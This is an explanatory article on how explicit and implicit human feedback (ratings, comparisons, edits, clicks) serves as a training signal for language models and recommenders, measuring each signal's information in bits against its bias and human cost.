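# Explicit and implicit human feedback as training signals: what each reveals about preferences, and at what cost

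## What feedback tells a model and how its information is measured

In machine learning, human feedback is evidence from people about how good a system's outputs are, which developers use to train the system. For language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, it comes in two broad forms. People judge outputs when asked, by rating an answer or picking the better of two. They also act on outputs by editing a text, correcting a mistake, accepting or ignoring a suggestion, or leaving. Developers can train on both forms, and in practice they need to weigh how much each reveals about what people want against the human time it takes.

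Suppose a user asks a chatbot to draft an email that moves a meeting to Thursday. The user might give the draft four stars or choose between two drafts side by side. They might also rewrite the second paragraph and send the result, type "too formal, and you left out the new date", send the draft unchanged, or close the tab. Each of these six responses is indirect evidence of how much the user values the draft.

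### How feedback changes a model

A language model is first trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next word or piece of a word. At that stage, it continues a prompt instead of answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from the untuned Llama 3.1 405B. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced the right name and then continued with governors, treaties and calendar facts.

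The standard recipe for turning such a model into an assistant comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT in three steps with about 40 contractors. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, the contractors (known as labelers) wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.

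In the second step the labelers ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to each prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. OpenAI then trained a reward model on the rankings: a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, its prediction of how much people will like the answer. The link between that number and a human choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If drafts A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a person prefers A is

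$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred by a labeler. The response with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the gap is 1, 88% if it is 2, and 95% if it is 3. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible.

The third step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model toward high-scoring ones. A penalty holds it near its starting point, because the reward model's scores are only trustworthy for answers like those that people have judged. In symbols, training maximises

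$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model from the first step. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two models' probabilities have drifted apart, and $\lambda$ sets the price of drifting. Reward model plus reinforcement learning is what people mean by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The effect was large for its day. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

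Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the exact solution to the objective above, in which the best model multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales. Solving for the reward gives $\lambda \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels because Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Developers can then train directly on the resulting formula, which is written in terms of the language model's own probabilities. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the update is larger when the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round.

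Comparisons alone cannot show whether both email drafts were excellent or both useless, because adding 10 to the reward of each cancels out and leaves every predicted choice the same. Lambert notes that in practice, the chosen answer in a preference pair need not be correct, only better than the other answer.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. According to Lambert, as of September 2026, the fastest-moving part of training after the initial stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and preference data mostly shapes style and qualities that are hard to test for. Much of that preference data now comes from other AI models, but the large companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. They also need it to be recent, because feedback works best when it is on-policy, meaning that it concerns outputs of the model version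 being trained. In practice, people often settle for outputs from a closely related model.

None of these methods depends on where a preference came from. If the user rewrites the email, the new version and the original form a pair, just as two ranked drafts do.

### Where explicit feedback ends

Explicit feedback, such as a star rating or a side-by-side comparison, is a judgement a person gives on request or by pressing a button meant for judging. Implicit feedback is evidence of a preference in something a person does for another purpose, such as editing an email because it has to be sent. Some implicit feedback consists of words. The rest consists of behavioural traces, which are logged actions or timings such as a click, a pause or a closed tab.

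A complaint typed during a chat is hard to classify as explicit or implicit feedback. "Too formal" is as plain a judgement as a star rating, but nobody asked for it, and the user typed it to get a better email. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, found such remarks in up to about 30% of conversations in chat logs and called them explicit. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used the same categories and some of the same conversations but called the remarks implicit.

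One of the two groups was looking at the content of the feedback and the other at its occasion. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates the two. One of its dimensions is form. A button or slider gives a value that a program can use directly, while speech, gesture or gaze needs another model to interpret it. Another dimension is whether the person volunteers the feedback or answers a query. On this scheme, "too formal" is implicit in form and volunteered. It is also implicit under the definition based on purpose, but its content is explicit, so it should be treated separately from clicks.

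Implicit feedback can also be deliberate. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of Chinese social media platforms, mainly Xiaohongshu and Douyin, and found that some used seemingly natural behaviour to influence the algorithm. For example, some skipped quickly past videos of a kind they normally enjoy, hoping for more variety, which a log records as dislike. Li and colleagues call this intentional implicit feedback. It shows that the meaning of a behaviour can change once people learn that a system is recording it.

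### Three senses of "true preference"

A true preference is the value a person places on an output. No signal shows it directly, and "true preference" can mean at least three things.

A preference can mean momentary liking, such as the pleasure a user feels on reading a warm, fluent draft. A thumbs-up pressed within two seconds measures something close to this.

Preference can mean consistent choice, the pattern a user's choices would show over many similar decisions once slips averaged out. Reward models are built on this sense. It is justified by a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose choices follow certain consistency rules chooses as if maximising a numerical score. Lambert lists reasons to doubt that real judgements follow these rules. Preferences drift, and people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Their answers also change with how an interface displays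 the options and when they judge many examples in a row.

Preference can also mean judgement on reflection, such as what the user would say the next day, after the recipient of a message has written back to ask which Thursday it meant. This judgement draws on facts the user lacked when choosing, and it can overrule habits the user would rather not have. It is the most demanding of the three senses and the hardest to collect. It differs most from behaviour in products that compete for people's time.

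Feedback signals also differ in whose preference they reflect. InstructGPT's labelers had not written most of the prompts they judged, so they had to guess what the writer wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the guess could be wrong. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that users edit because they need the result themselves, so an edit reflects the preference of the person the output is for. It may still not capture what that person would endorse on reflection, since people in a hurry fix what is quick to fix.

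### Preference measured in bits

To compare such different signals one needs a common unit, and information theory supplies it. The entropy of an uncertain quantity measures how unsure one is about it before looking:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the i-th possibility. If the user is equally likely to prefer draft A or draft B, the entropy is 1 bit. If A is the favourite at 90%, it is 0.47 bits, because there is less left to learn. Mutual information is the average drop in entropy that comes from seeing a signal: entropy before, minus the entropy that remains afterwards. The mutual information between a signal and the preference behind it gives the signal's yield in preference bits.

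InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which can be used to estimate how much information noise removes from a comparison. Suppose each pair of answers has one better answer, equally likely to be either, and each labeler independently picks it with probability $a$. Two labelers then agree with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$, and setting this to 0.726 gives $a$ of about 0.84. A label that is right 84% of the time still leaves 0.64 bits of uncertainty about which answer is better. The mutual information between the label and the better answer is therefore about 0.36 bits, roughly a third of what an error-free comparison would provide.

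That calculation assumes that all disagreement is error. If instead every labeler reports their own taste perfectly and tastes differ, each label carries a full bit about the labeler but only 0.15 bits about another person whose taste matches the labeler's 72.6% of the time. The agreement rate is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether disagreement comes from error or from differing tastes.

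Whether a user leaves is much weaker evidence than a comparison. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of users are satisfied with their email draft, and that 80% of the satisfied users and 60% of the dissatisfied ones leave without sending another message. Observing whether a user left then provides 0.035 bits about whether they were satisfied, so it takes about ten such observations to match one noisy comparison. If both groups left at the same rate, it would provide zero bits, however many departures a company logged.

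Counting observations can also overstate how much information feedback holds. A labeler who ranks nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons, but nine answers have only 362,880 possible orders, so the whole ranking holds at most 18.5 bits. Much of the information in each comparison is already in the others. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled such comparisons into one dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass.

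### Feedback as a noisy choice

Bradley–Terry covers two drafts side by side. To put an edit or a closed tab on the same footing takes something more general, and Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, provide it. They wrote about robots, but the idea carries over. Whatever a person does, treat it as a choice from a set of options, including options that nobody displayed. Then work out which outcome each option stands for. The probability of choosing option $c$ from the set $\mathcal{C}$ is

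$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta\, r(c')}}$$

where $r(c)$ is the reward of the outcome that $c$ stands for. The number $\beta$ expresses how reliably the person picks the better option: at zero the choice is random, and as it grows mistakes vanish. With two options and $\beta$ equal to 1, this is Bradley–Terry again.

Applied to the email, the recipe gives roughly the following.

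| What the user does | Options the user had | What the choice suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two drafts | The two drafts | The chosen draft has the higher reward |
| Presses thumbs up or down | The two buttons | The draft beat, or fell short of, what the user expected |
| Edits the draft | Every text within reach of the user's effort | The edited text beats the original and the other rewrites |
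| Complains | Everything the user might have typed | Drafts that fit the complaint beat drafts that fit other remarks |
| Sends it unchanged | Send, or change something first | No improvement seemed worth the effort |
| Leaves | Leave, or carry on | Stopping beat continuing, out of satisfaction or despair |

Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a learner based on how well it did compared with what they expected. If people rate a model this way, a thumbs-down on a good draft makes sense when the model's high reputation led them to expect a better one, and it would be wrong to read the rating as "bad."

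The table also shows why an edit can be so informative. A choice between two options yields at most 1 bit, while a choice among 1,024 yields at most 10, and a user can rewrite an email in far more than 1,024 ways. These are upper limits, though, and only information that depends on the user's preferences counts as preference bits. If the user replaces "Thursday" with "Thursday 14th", the edit mostly adds a calendar fact and reveals hardly anything about how they like emails to read.

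Jeon and colleagues warn that large option sets are risky when they are implicit, because nobody observes an implicit set and the developer may get it wrong. For example, the developer might assume that the user weighed every possible rewrite when the user only glanced at the first line and pressed send. The formula would then count the untouched paragraphs as approved, even though the user never considered them.

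Users also choose which kind of feedback to give. A user who closes the tab, for example, has chosen not to complain or edit. Jeon and colleagues call this the meta-choice, and their experiments suggest that a learner that accounts for it can get more information from the same data.

Once every signal has a formula of this kind, a developer can choose to ask next for the one with the largest expected mutual information, after subtracting a penalty for human time if necessary. When Jeon and colleagues ran this calculation in simulated environments, full demonstrations were the best signal to request early on, when little was known, and comparisons became better later for fine adjustment. For the email, that would mean asking the user to write one example email first and to compare drafts afterwards.

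That ordering depends on $\beta$. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found that when people perform badly, comparisons are more informative than demonstrations from the start, even if $\beta$ is the same for both. They also found that underestimating people's reliability does little harm, while overestimating it can ruin the result. If one draft is better by a reward gap of 1 and the user picks the other by mistake, the true rewards give that mistake a probability of 27% with $\beta$ at 1, but only 0.7% with $\beta$ at 5. A single mistake therefore counts 40 times as heavily against the true rewards at the higher $\beta$.

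The remedy in their experiments needed only 20 responses. They gave people a known goal and fitted $\beta$ to their responses before learning unknown preferences. The tasks were mostly small grid worlds, and a chatbot's users will not complete a calibration round. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a click or an edit always reveals the same amount about preferences.

### What bits leave out

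Mutual information measures how much someone could learn about preferences from a signal if they knew exactly how preferences give rise to it. For example, if a user always picks the worse of two drafts, each choice carries a full bit, because anyone who knows the habit can reverse the choices. But a training process that treats each chosen draft as the better one gets every pair wrong. Developers seldom know exactly how preferences produce feedback, and their mistaken assumptions introduce bias.

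Noise is random error, which averages out as observations accumulate. Bias is systematic error, which remains however many there are. When someone estimates a quantity by averaging $n$ independent observations, the expected squared error is

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{n}$$

Suppose a company wants to measure, on a numerical scale, how much its users value a warm tone in emails. It can buy unbiased labels with a variance of 1. It also has free usage logs with a variance of 100 and a bias of 0.2. The bias might arise because the people who send drafts unchanged are the ones in a hurry.

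| Free log entries | Squared error | Paid labels with the same error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.04 | about 1 |
| 2,500 | 0.08 | 12.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0401 | 24.9 |
| Unlimited | 0.04 | 25 |

The logs' error can never fall below 0.2², or 0.04, which 25 paid labels can match. An unlimited supply of free logs is therefore worth at most 25 labels. The first 10,000 entries provide most of that value, and the next 990,000 add the equivalent of five labels. As of 2026, Lambert puts the price of one human preference label at about one dollar to more than ten. At those prices, the entire log is worth roughly 25 to 250 dollars for this one question.

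Logs are more useful than this suggests, for two reasons. First, a company has thousands of questions, one for each kind of email and each kind of user, and the same log provides evidence on all of them. Second, if the bias is the same everywhere, a few labels can remove it. Suppose a company has unlimited logs for each of 400 kinds of email and buys one label per kind. The average difference between labels and logs then estimates the shared bias with a squared error of 1/400, or 0.0025. Subtracting that estimate from the logs makes each of the 400 results as accurate as if the company had bought 400 labels for it alone. This works only if the bias really is shared, which the company would have to check.

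Paid labels are also biased in practice. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", while labels from AI models, which cost less than a cent each, are low-noise and high-bias. Human bias is low only by comparison, and the same book notes that human judges are known to favour longer answers, particular formatting, strong openings and agreement with their own views. A labeler who has to guess what a stranger wants adds another distortion.

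### Four measures of a signal's worth

The value of a feedback signal therefore depends on four things. Two of them are information per observation and bias. Information per observation is the number of bits of information about a preference that one rating, edit or click provides. Bias is the error that would remain even after unlimited observations, and it depends on which of the three senses of preference is being measured. For example, a signal may track momentary liking almost perfectly but be a badly biased measure of reflective judgement.

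Human cost is the time and attention the signal takes from a person, plus any money paid for it. A comparison by a contractor requires both. An edit takes minutes, but the user would have spent them anyway, so learning from it requires almost nothing extra. A request for a rating falls in between, because the user isn't paid but the request takes a few seconds and may annoy them.

Coverage is the share of users and situations that produce a signal, and low coverage is the main weakness of voluntary ratings. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) note in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* that users rarely give explicit feedback on a language model's answers. Li and colleagues report the same of recommender systems, where rating takes effort and the few who do it tend to be the more expressive users. Because the people who give ratings are not a random sample, low coverage usually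 biases the signal as well as slowing learning, and collecting more ratings from the same people will not remove the bias.

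## Star ratings: bits per rating and per second

Researchers have estimated both how much a film rating reveals about preferences and how many seconds it takes. A finer rating scale lets people express more, but it takes longer to use, and people who rate more slowly give fewer ratings. To help choose between interfaces such as thumbs, stars and sliders, Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *How Many Bits Per Rating*, proposed comparing the preference bits each one collects per second of a user's time.

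They use "preference" to mean consistent choice, so a viewer who reliably gives four stars to films and later regrets watching them counts as preferring those films.

### Asking for the same rating twice

The mutual information $I(R;\pi)$ measures how much a rating $R$ tells us about the preference $\pi$ behind it. Computing it requires knowing how often each rating occurs with each preference, but nobody can observe the preference. Kluver and colleagues instead have people rate the same film twice, some time apart, and measure how much information each of the two ratings, $R_1$ and $R_2$, gives about the other.

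This works because of a theorem called the data processing inequality. If the preference is the only thing that connects the two ratings, then $R_1$ can help predict $R_2$ only by way of what it reveals about the preference. It can't reveal more about $R_2$ than it does about $\pi$:

$$I(R_1;R_2) \le I(R;\pi)$$

The left side needs only pairs of ratings, which a website can collect, and it gives a lower bound on the right side.

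The bound can be fairly loose. Suppose a user likes half of all films and presses the correct thumb 93% of the time. Two presses for the same film then agree 87% of the time, and the mutual information between them is 0.44 bits, compared with 0.63 bits between one press and the user's preference. The re-rating estimate is almost a third too low because both presses are noisy.

One of the method's two assumptions is that the ratings are independent of each other once the preference is fixed. Memory breaks this assumption. If someone picks thumbs up or thumbs down at random, remembers the choice and repeats it, the two ratings match perfectly. The calculation then gives 1 bit, even though the ratings contain no information about the preference.

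The other assumption is that the same preference produced both ratings. The longer researchers wait for people to forget their first rating, the less plausible this becomes, because tastes can change in the meantime. A change in taste adds another noisy step between the ratings, so the estimate is still a valid lower bound, but a looser one. Memory is the more harmful source of error because it can push the estimate above the true value, so researchers should prefer a long gap.

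The interface can also affect how closely a user's two ratings of the same film agree. *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley, Lam and colleagues, 2003) reports experiments on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. According to lecture slides from the University of Michigan, users who re-rated films were consistent about 60% of the time, and more often when the site showed them an accurate "predicted" rating. Seeing the prediction may account for some of that extra consistency.

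Re-rating detects noise but not bias. If someone gives every long film an extra star, they will probably do so both times, and the habit will be mistaken for preference. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) describes a similar problem with AI annotators. People and a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, each judged the sections of 50 research papers twice. The model's judgements were more consistent than the people's, but the paper warns that a model can also repeat a systematic bias.

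### What each scale yields

Kluver and colleagues applied the method to the ratings from Cosley's experiments, which used three scales: like or dislike, six points from −3 to +3 with no zero, and ten points made up of five stars in half-star steps. They took rating times from a different study, *Rating* (2011), in which Sparling and Sen timed 348 people in an online survey.

| Scale | Maximum possible bits | Estimated bits per rating | Bits per second | Implied seconds per rating |
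|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-point | 1 | 0.423 | 0.108 | 3.9 |
| 6-point | 2.58 | 0.825 | not given | not given |
| 10-point | 3.32 | 0.813 | 0.188 | 4.3 |

The last column is the bits per rating divided by the bits per second. Going from two points to ten adds 92% to the information and only 11% to the time, so the ten-point scale collects 74% more bits per second. It would collect fewer than the two-point scale only if a rating took more than 7.5 seconds. The time difference is small because much of the work is the same on any scale. Sparling and Sen suggest that people first recall the film and then evaluate it, and the number of buttons mainly affects the second stage.

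Going from a six-point scale to a ten-point scale adds no information. In simulations, Kluver and colleagues found that information per rating rises with the number of options, then plateaus at a level that depends on how noisy the ratings are. Extra steps mostly record noise once the steps are smaller than a person's inconsistency.

These estimates are less precise than their three decimal places suggest, because Sparling and Sen didn't time a ten-point scale. For films, they measured 3.91 seconds with thumbs, 4.09 with five stars and 5.13 with a 100-point slider. Interpolating between the stars and the slider on a logarithmic scale gives the implied 4.3 seconds, so Kluver and colleagues probably did something similar.

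Sparling and Sen also divided the time spent on each page by the number of items shown, including those that people skipped. Participants rated only 56% of the films, so a completed rating took considerably longer than 4 seconds, and the true bits per second are lower for every scale. Finer scales led to slightly more skipping. People rated 73.9% of items with thumbs, 69.5% with stars and 67.9% with the slider. Correcting for this extra skipping reduces the ten-point scale's lead from 74% to about 60%. Unlike ordinary websites, the survey also awarded points for speed.

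A direct test would assign users at random to different scales, have them rate the same films twice and time them. Kluver and colleagues said in their 2012 talk that neither they nor anyone else had done this. In *Rating support interfaces to improve user experience and recommender accuracy*, Nguyen, Kluver and colleagues later found that people rated more consistently when the interface showed them examples to compare against. That suggests a site can reduce noise without changing its scale.

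### The ceiling on prediction

Inconsistent ratings also limit how accurate any recommender can appear. Suppose each rating is a person's true value plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. A recommender that predicted every true value exactly would still have an average squared error of $\sigma^2$. We can estimate this noise by having people rate the same film twice, because the difference between a person's two ratings has variance $2\sigma^2$. If the two ratings typically differ by 0.8 stars, the noise is about 0.57 stars, and no recommender can get its typical error below that. Xavier Amatriain and colleagues studied this limit, which others call the "magic barrier", in 2009 by having people rate the same films repeatedly.

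The limit applies to reward models too. By the earlier estimate for InstructGPT's labelers, a reward model that always identified the better answer would match a single labeler's choice only 84% of the time. A developer who saw that score might keep trying to improve a model that already made no errors. Averaging several labels for each test item raises the highest score a model can reach, but takes more human time.

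Noise can even change which of two systems looks better. *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017) describes an experiment in which people rated film trailers several times. Only 35% always gave a trailer the same rating, about half used two different ratings, and 15% used three or more. The paper argues that one recommender can therefore beat another in one trial and lose to it when the trial is repeated.

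The rating scale affects this ceiling too. Kluver and colleagues also used Jester, a dataset of joke ratings, to measure how much information a recommender's predictions contain when it learns from ratings on scales of 2 to 100 points. Predictions were most informative when the ratings used a ten-point scale.

### More ratings or finer ratings

All of this favours fairly fine scales if people give the same number of ratings whatever the scale, but on real websites they may not. *The Effect of Feedback Granularity on Recommender Systems Performance* (2022) varied the fineness of the ratings and the probability that a rating existed. Coarser ratings made some algorithms worse at putting the right items at the top of a list. But in most cases even a small drop in the number of ratings had a larger effect, and the paper recommends simple scales that more people will use.

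Netflix made that choice in April 2017, when it replaced five stars with thumbs up and thumbs down. Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* reports a "200% increase in ratings activity" in tests, or three times as many ratings. The tests covered hundreds of thousands of users in 2016 according to *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down* (Samuelson, 2017), but millions of subscribers over the preceding year according to *Netflix is looking for a thumbs-up as star ratings fade away* (Liedtke, 2017).

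Kluver's estimates give a rough idea of what Netflix gained from replacing stars with thumbs. They don't cover five whole stars, but 0.82 bits per rating, the value for both finer scales, is a reasonable substitute. A hundred star ratings then provide 82 bits, and the 300 thumbs that replace them provide 127. Thumbs provide more information in total if they bring in about twice as many ratings, and Netflix reported three times as many. However, its users spent almost three times as long rating to provide 55% more information. The finer scale is therefore better for someone with a fixed number of hours of people's attention, but Netflix gains from the coarser one because it doesn't pay for its viewers' time and is short of viewers willing to rate at all.

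Most of Netflix's 200% increase in ratings, though, probably came from members understanding what the thumbs were for, rather than from having fewer options. Netflix's explanation is that members misunderstood the stars because they were used to shopping and review sites, where a rating goes into a public average, whereas thumbs were clearly a way to get better suggestions. A thumbs-down also had an immediate use, since it removed the title from the member's home page. In Sparling and Sen's survey, where the instructions explained each scale, people rated only 6% more items with thumbs than with stars. The survey understates the effect on people who hadn't already agreed to rate things, as its participants had, but 6% is still far below 200%.

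The change also altered which preference Netflix was measuring. Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* (2017) quotes Todd Yellin, a Netflix vice president, on the gap between how people rated titles and what they watched. He gave the example of a viewer who would give five stars to a documentary about unrest in Ukraine and three to the latest Adam Sandler film. Stars prompt viewers to judge a title's quality, while thumbs record whether they liked it, a distinction Quartz drew in the headline of *Netflix doesn't care whether you think the film is good*. A developer who pools the two kinds of rating is therefore averaging judgments of quality with reports of enjoyment.

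Netflix's *Double the Thumbs For Even Better Recommendations* announced in 2022 that a third button, for titles people love, would join thumbs up and thumbs down, because feelings "can go beyond a simple like or dislike". Coarse scales can also introduce bias. The University of Michigan slides report that Cosley's like/dislike scale skewed ratings upward, perhaps because people who thought a film was just all right had to pick one of the two and tended to pick "like".

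Finer scales aren't always less biased, however. Ganzfried and Yusuf (2016), in *Optimal Number of Choices in Rating Contexts*, consider items of which half deserve 30 out of 100 and half deserve 60, so that the true average is 45. If people round to the nearest of two options, 25 and 75, the average comes out at 50. With three options, at about 17, 50 and 83, it comes out at 33, which is further off. (Ganzfried and Yusuf also cite work on preference bits per second as a point in favour of coarse scales. Kluver's figures show the opposite.)

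### Rating a page of model text

People can rate a film from memory, but they have to read a chatbot's answer before rating it. Sparling and Sen's survey included a task closer to rating a chatbot's answer, in which participants read product reviews on the page and rated their helpfulness. This took 15.5 seconds per review with thumbs, 16.4 with stars and 17.1 with the slider. Rating with the slider took 31% longer than with thumbs for films, but only 10% longer for reviews.

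For longer texts, the choice of scale hardly affects the time a rating takes. A 500-word answer takes about two minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so an extra second spent choosing among ten options adds less than 1%. If a rating of an answer contained as much information as a rating of a film, an hour of reading and rating answers would yield about 24 bits on the ten-point scale and 13 with thumbs. An hour of rating remembered films on the ten-point scale would yield about 680 bits. Almost all the cost of a paid judgement of text is reading, so a company that has paid for the reading should ask for a detailed rating, or for several ratings of different qualities. Asking for a comparison instead would mean paying the rater to read a second text.

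It is uncertain whether a rating of model text contains that much information, because few studies have asked people to rate the same answers twice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of model responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay with the order reversed. They gave the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. They were at least as consistent as Cosley's film raters, but with only 24 repeats, the true rate of agreement for overall similarity could be from about 47% to 82%. Similarity is also a more factual question than how much someone likes an answer.

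Agreement between different people avoids the problem of memory, since one person can't remember another's rating. It measures the part of a judgement that people share. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 model responses, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. If the ratings followed a normal distribution, that would correspond to about 2 bits per rating, far more than any of the film estimates. InstructGPT's labelers, who chose between answers from similar models, agreed much less. A correlation as high as 0.967 is easier to reach when some responses are plainly good and others plainly bad, so we may learn little from it about the close calls that matter in training a good model.

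AI judges are easy to re-test because a model has no memory of its previous verdict when it is run again. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran several judges three times on the same material. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, the most reliable judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. A developer could make the judge perfectly consistent by fixing its random choices, but its verdicts would carry no more information about what people want.

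Long texts also bias ratings, because people can rate them without finishing them. In Sparling and Sen's survey, longer reviews took longer to rate, but the effect was weakest for reviews that got one star or five. Participants seem to have read faster once they had made up their minds. If people read chatbot answers the same way, a long answer with a strong opening could get a high rating despite a serious mistake near the end, and the reward model would learn that the whole answer was good.

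People who use a chatbot for their own purposes would read its answers anyway, so rating one adds only the few seconds it takes to choose and click. Like Netflix, the developer has many users but few who rate. A single pair of buttons makes sense in this case, even though each press reveals less, as long as the people who press them are not too different from the people who don't.

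## Scores against pairwise comparisons

Comparing two answers means reading both, so a comparison has to reveal considerably more than a score to be worth a paid rater's time. In theory it reveals less, because a choice between two options holds at most 1 bit of information, while a score out of 100 could hold 6.6. Developers of language models still collect mostly comparisons, usually on the grounds that people compare more reliably than they score. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested that claim.

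### Seven tasks in two versions

One experiment compared scoring with pairwise comparison in seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each task had 100 workers, who were paid 20 cents each and randomly assigned to one of two versions. The scoring version asked for a number for every item, and the comparison version showed items in pairs and asked which had the larger number. Five tasks had correct answers: how much of a box a circle fills, how many words in a paragraph are misspelled, people's ages in photographs, distances between American cities, and the pitch of piano notes. The other two asked for opinions on the quality of advertising taglines and the relevance of image search results.

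To measure both versions in the same way, Shah and colleagues turned the scores into comparisons. They checked which of two consecutive items a worker had scored higher, and counted a tie as half an error. For the opinion tasks, "error" means how often the workers' answers disagreed with each other. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) reports the seven tasks again, with some figures changed. The table gives the 2014 figures, with the 2015 ones in brackets where they differ. Times are medians for the whole task.

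| Task | Items | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle areas | 25 | 6% | 18% (17%) | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages | 10 | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| City distances | 16 | 17% | 46% (20%) | 84 s | 305 s (144 s) |
| Piano notes | 10 | 20% | 31% (29%) | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 8 | 40% | 46% (42%) | 144 s (316 s) | 525 s |
| Search relevance | 20 | 22% (31%) | 27% (35%) | 105 s | 185 s |
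| Taglines | 10 | 29% (44%) | 31% (42%) | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing had a lower error rate than scoring on all seven tasks in 2014 and on six in 2015. The most dramatic result, for city distances, is the least trustworthy. The 2014 paper reports a 46% error rate for scoring, barely better than tossing a coin, while the 2015 paper reports 20%, only three points worse than comparing. Yet the 2015 paper keeps an older result that fits only the 46% figure. When Shah and colleagues pooled five workers' scores, the resulting ranking of distances still had about 46% of pairs in the wrong order (a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, of 0.085). Five people who were each wrong 20% of the time should do far better together. The figures are hard to reconcile, so the distance task is poor evidence either way.

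Of the seven tasks, the tagline task is the closest to judging a chatbot's answers, because workers judged the quality of writing. On that task, comparisons did better than scores by two points in 2014 and worse by two in 2015. The evidence for comparisons is much stronger for judging circles than for judging writing.

### Why the scores do not contain the comparisons

Shah and colleagues conclude from these results that people don't compare two circles by privately scoring each one. Someone can see that one circle is bigger without any idea what percentage of the box either fills. If people did compare by scoring, the data processing inequality, which made the re-rating estimate for films possible, would rule the results out. The comparison would depend only on which score was higher, so it couldn't hold more information than the scores.

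Rounding explains some of the gap. *A Case for Ordinal Peer-evaluation in MOOCs* (Shah, Bradley and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier run with 50 workers in which scores put 13.5% of the circle pairs in the wrong order and tied another 15.7%. Workers who compared the circles directly were wrong 6.5% of the time, so scoring produced about twice as many errors even without counting the ties.

Personal leniency can't explain the advantage of comparing, because each converted comparison used two scores from the same worker. Someone who overestimates every circle by ten points still gets the order right. Pooling scores from different people would add noise, because some people are more lenient than others, so in that respect the table understates the advantage.

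The inequality does hold for comparisons that a developer computes from existing scores. The 2013 paper converted 7,242 grades that students on an online course had given each other into 16,310 comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these got 27.2% of held-out comparisons wrong, while using each student's median grade got 24.1% wrong. The model caught up only once it allowed for some graders being better than others. So a company gains no information by turning its existing star ratings into pairs, and would have to ask people to make comparisons to get the benefit.

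### Time per answer

In the 2014 figures, the comparing version took workers 27% to 73% as long as the scoring version. These times cover a whole task, however, and Shah and colleagues don't state how many pairs it contained. Ten photographs make only five pairs if each appears once, so the comparing version may have asked for half as many answers.

Comparing circles seems to be faster than scoring them. The 2013 run had 25 questions in both versions, and if the later run kept that design, a comparison took 3.9 seconds and a score 7.2. For piano notes, Shah and colleagues estimated the pitch of every note from the comparisons, which is possible only if the pairs link all ten notes. That takes at least nine pairs, so if every worker saw the same pairs, a comparison took at most 7.3 seconds, against 13.4 for a score. The photographs did not form a linked set, and with five separate pairs, a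 comparison took 6.2 seconds, only slightly less than the 7.0 for a score.

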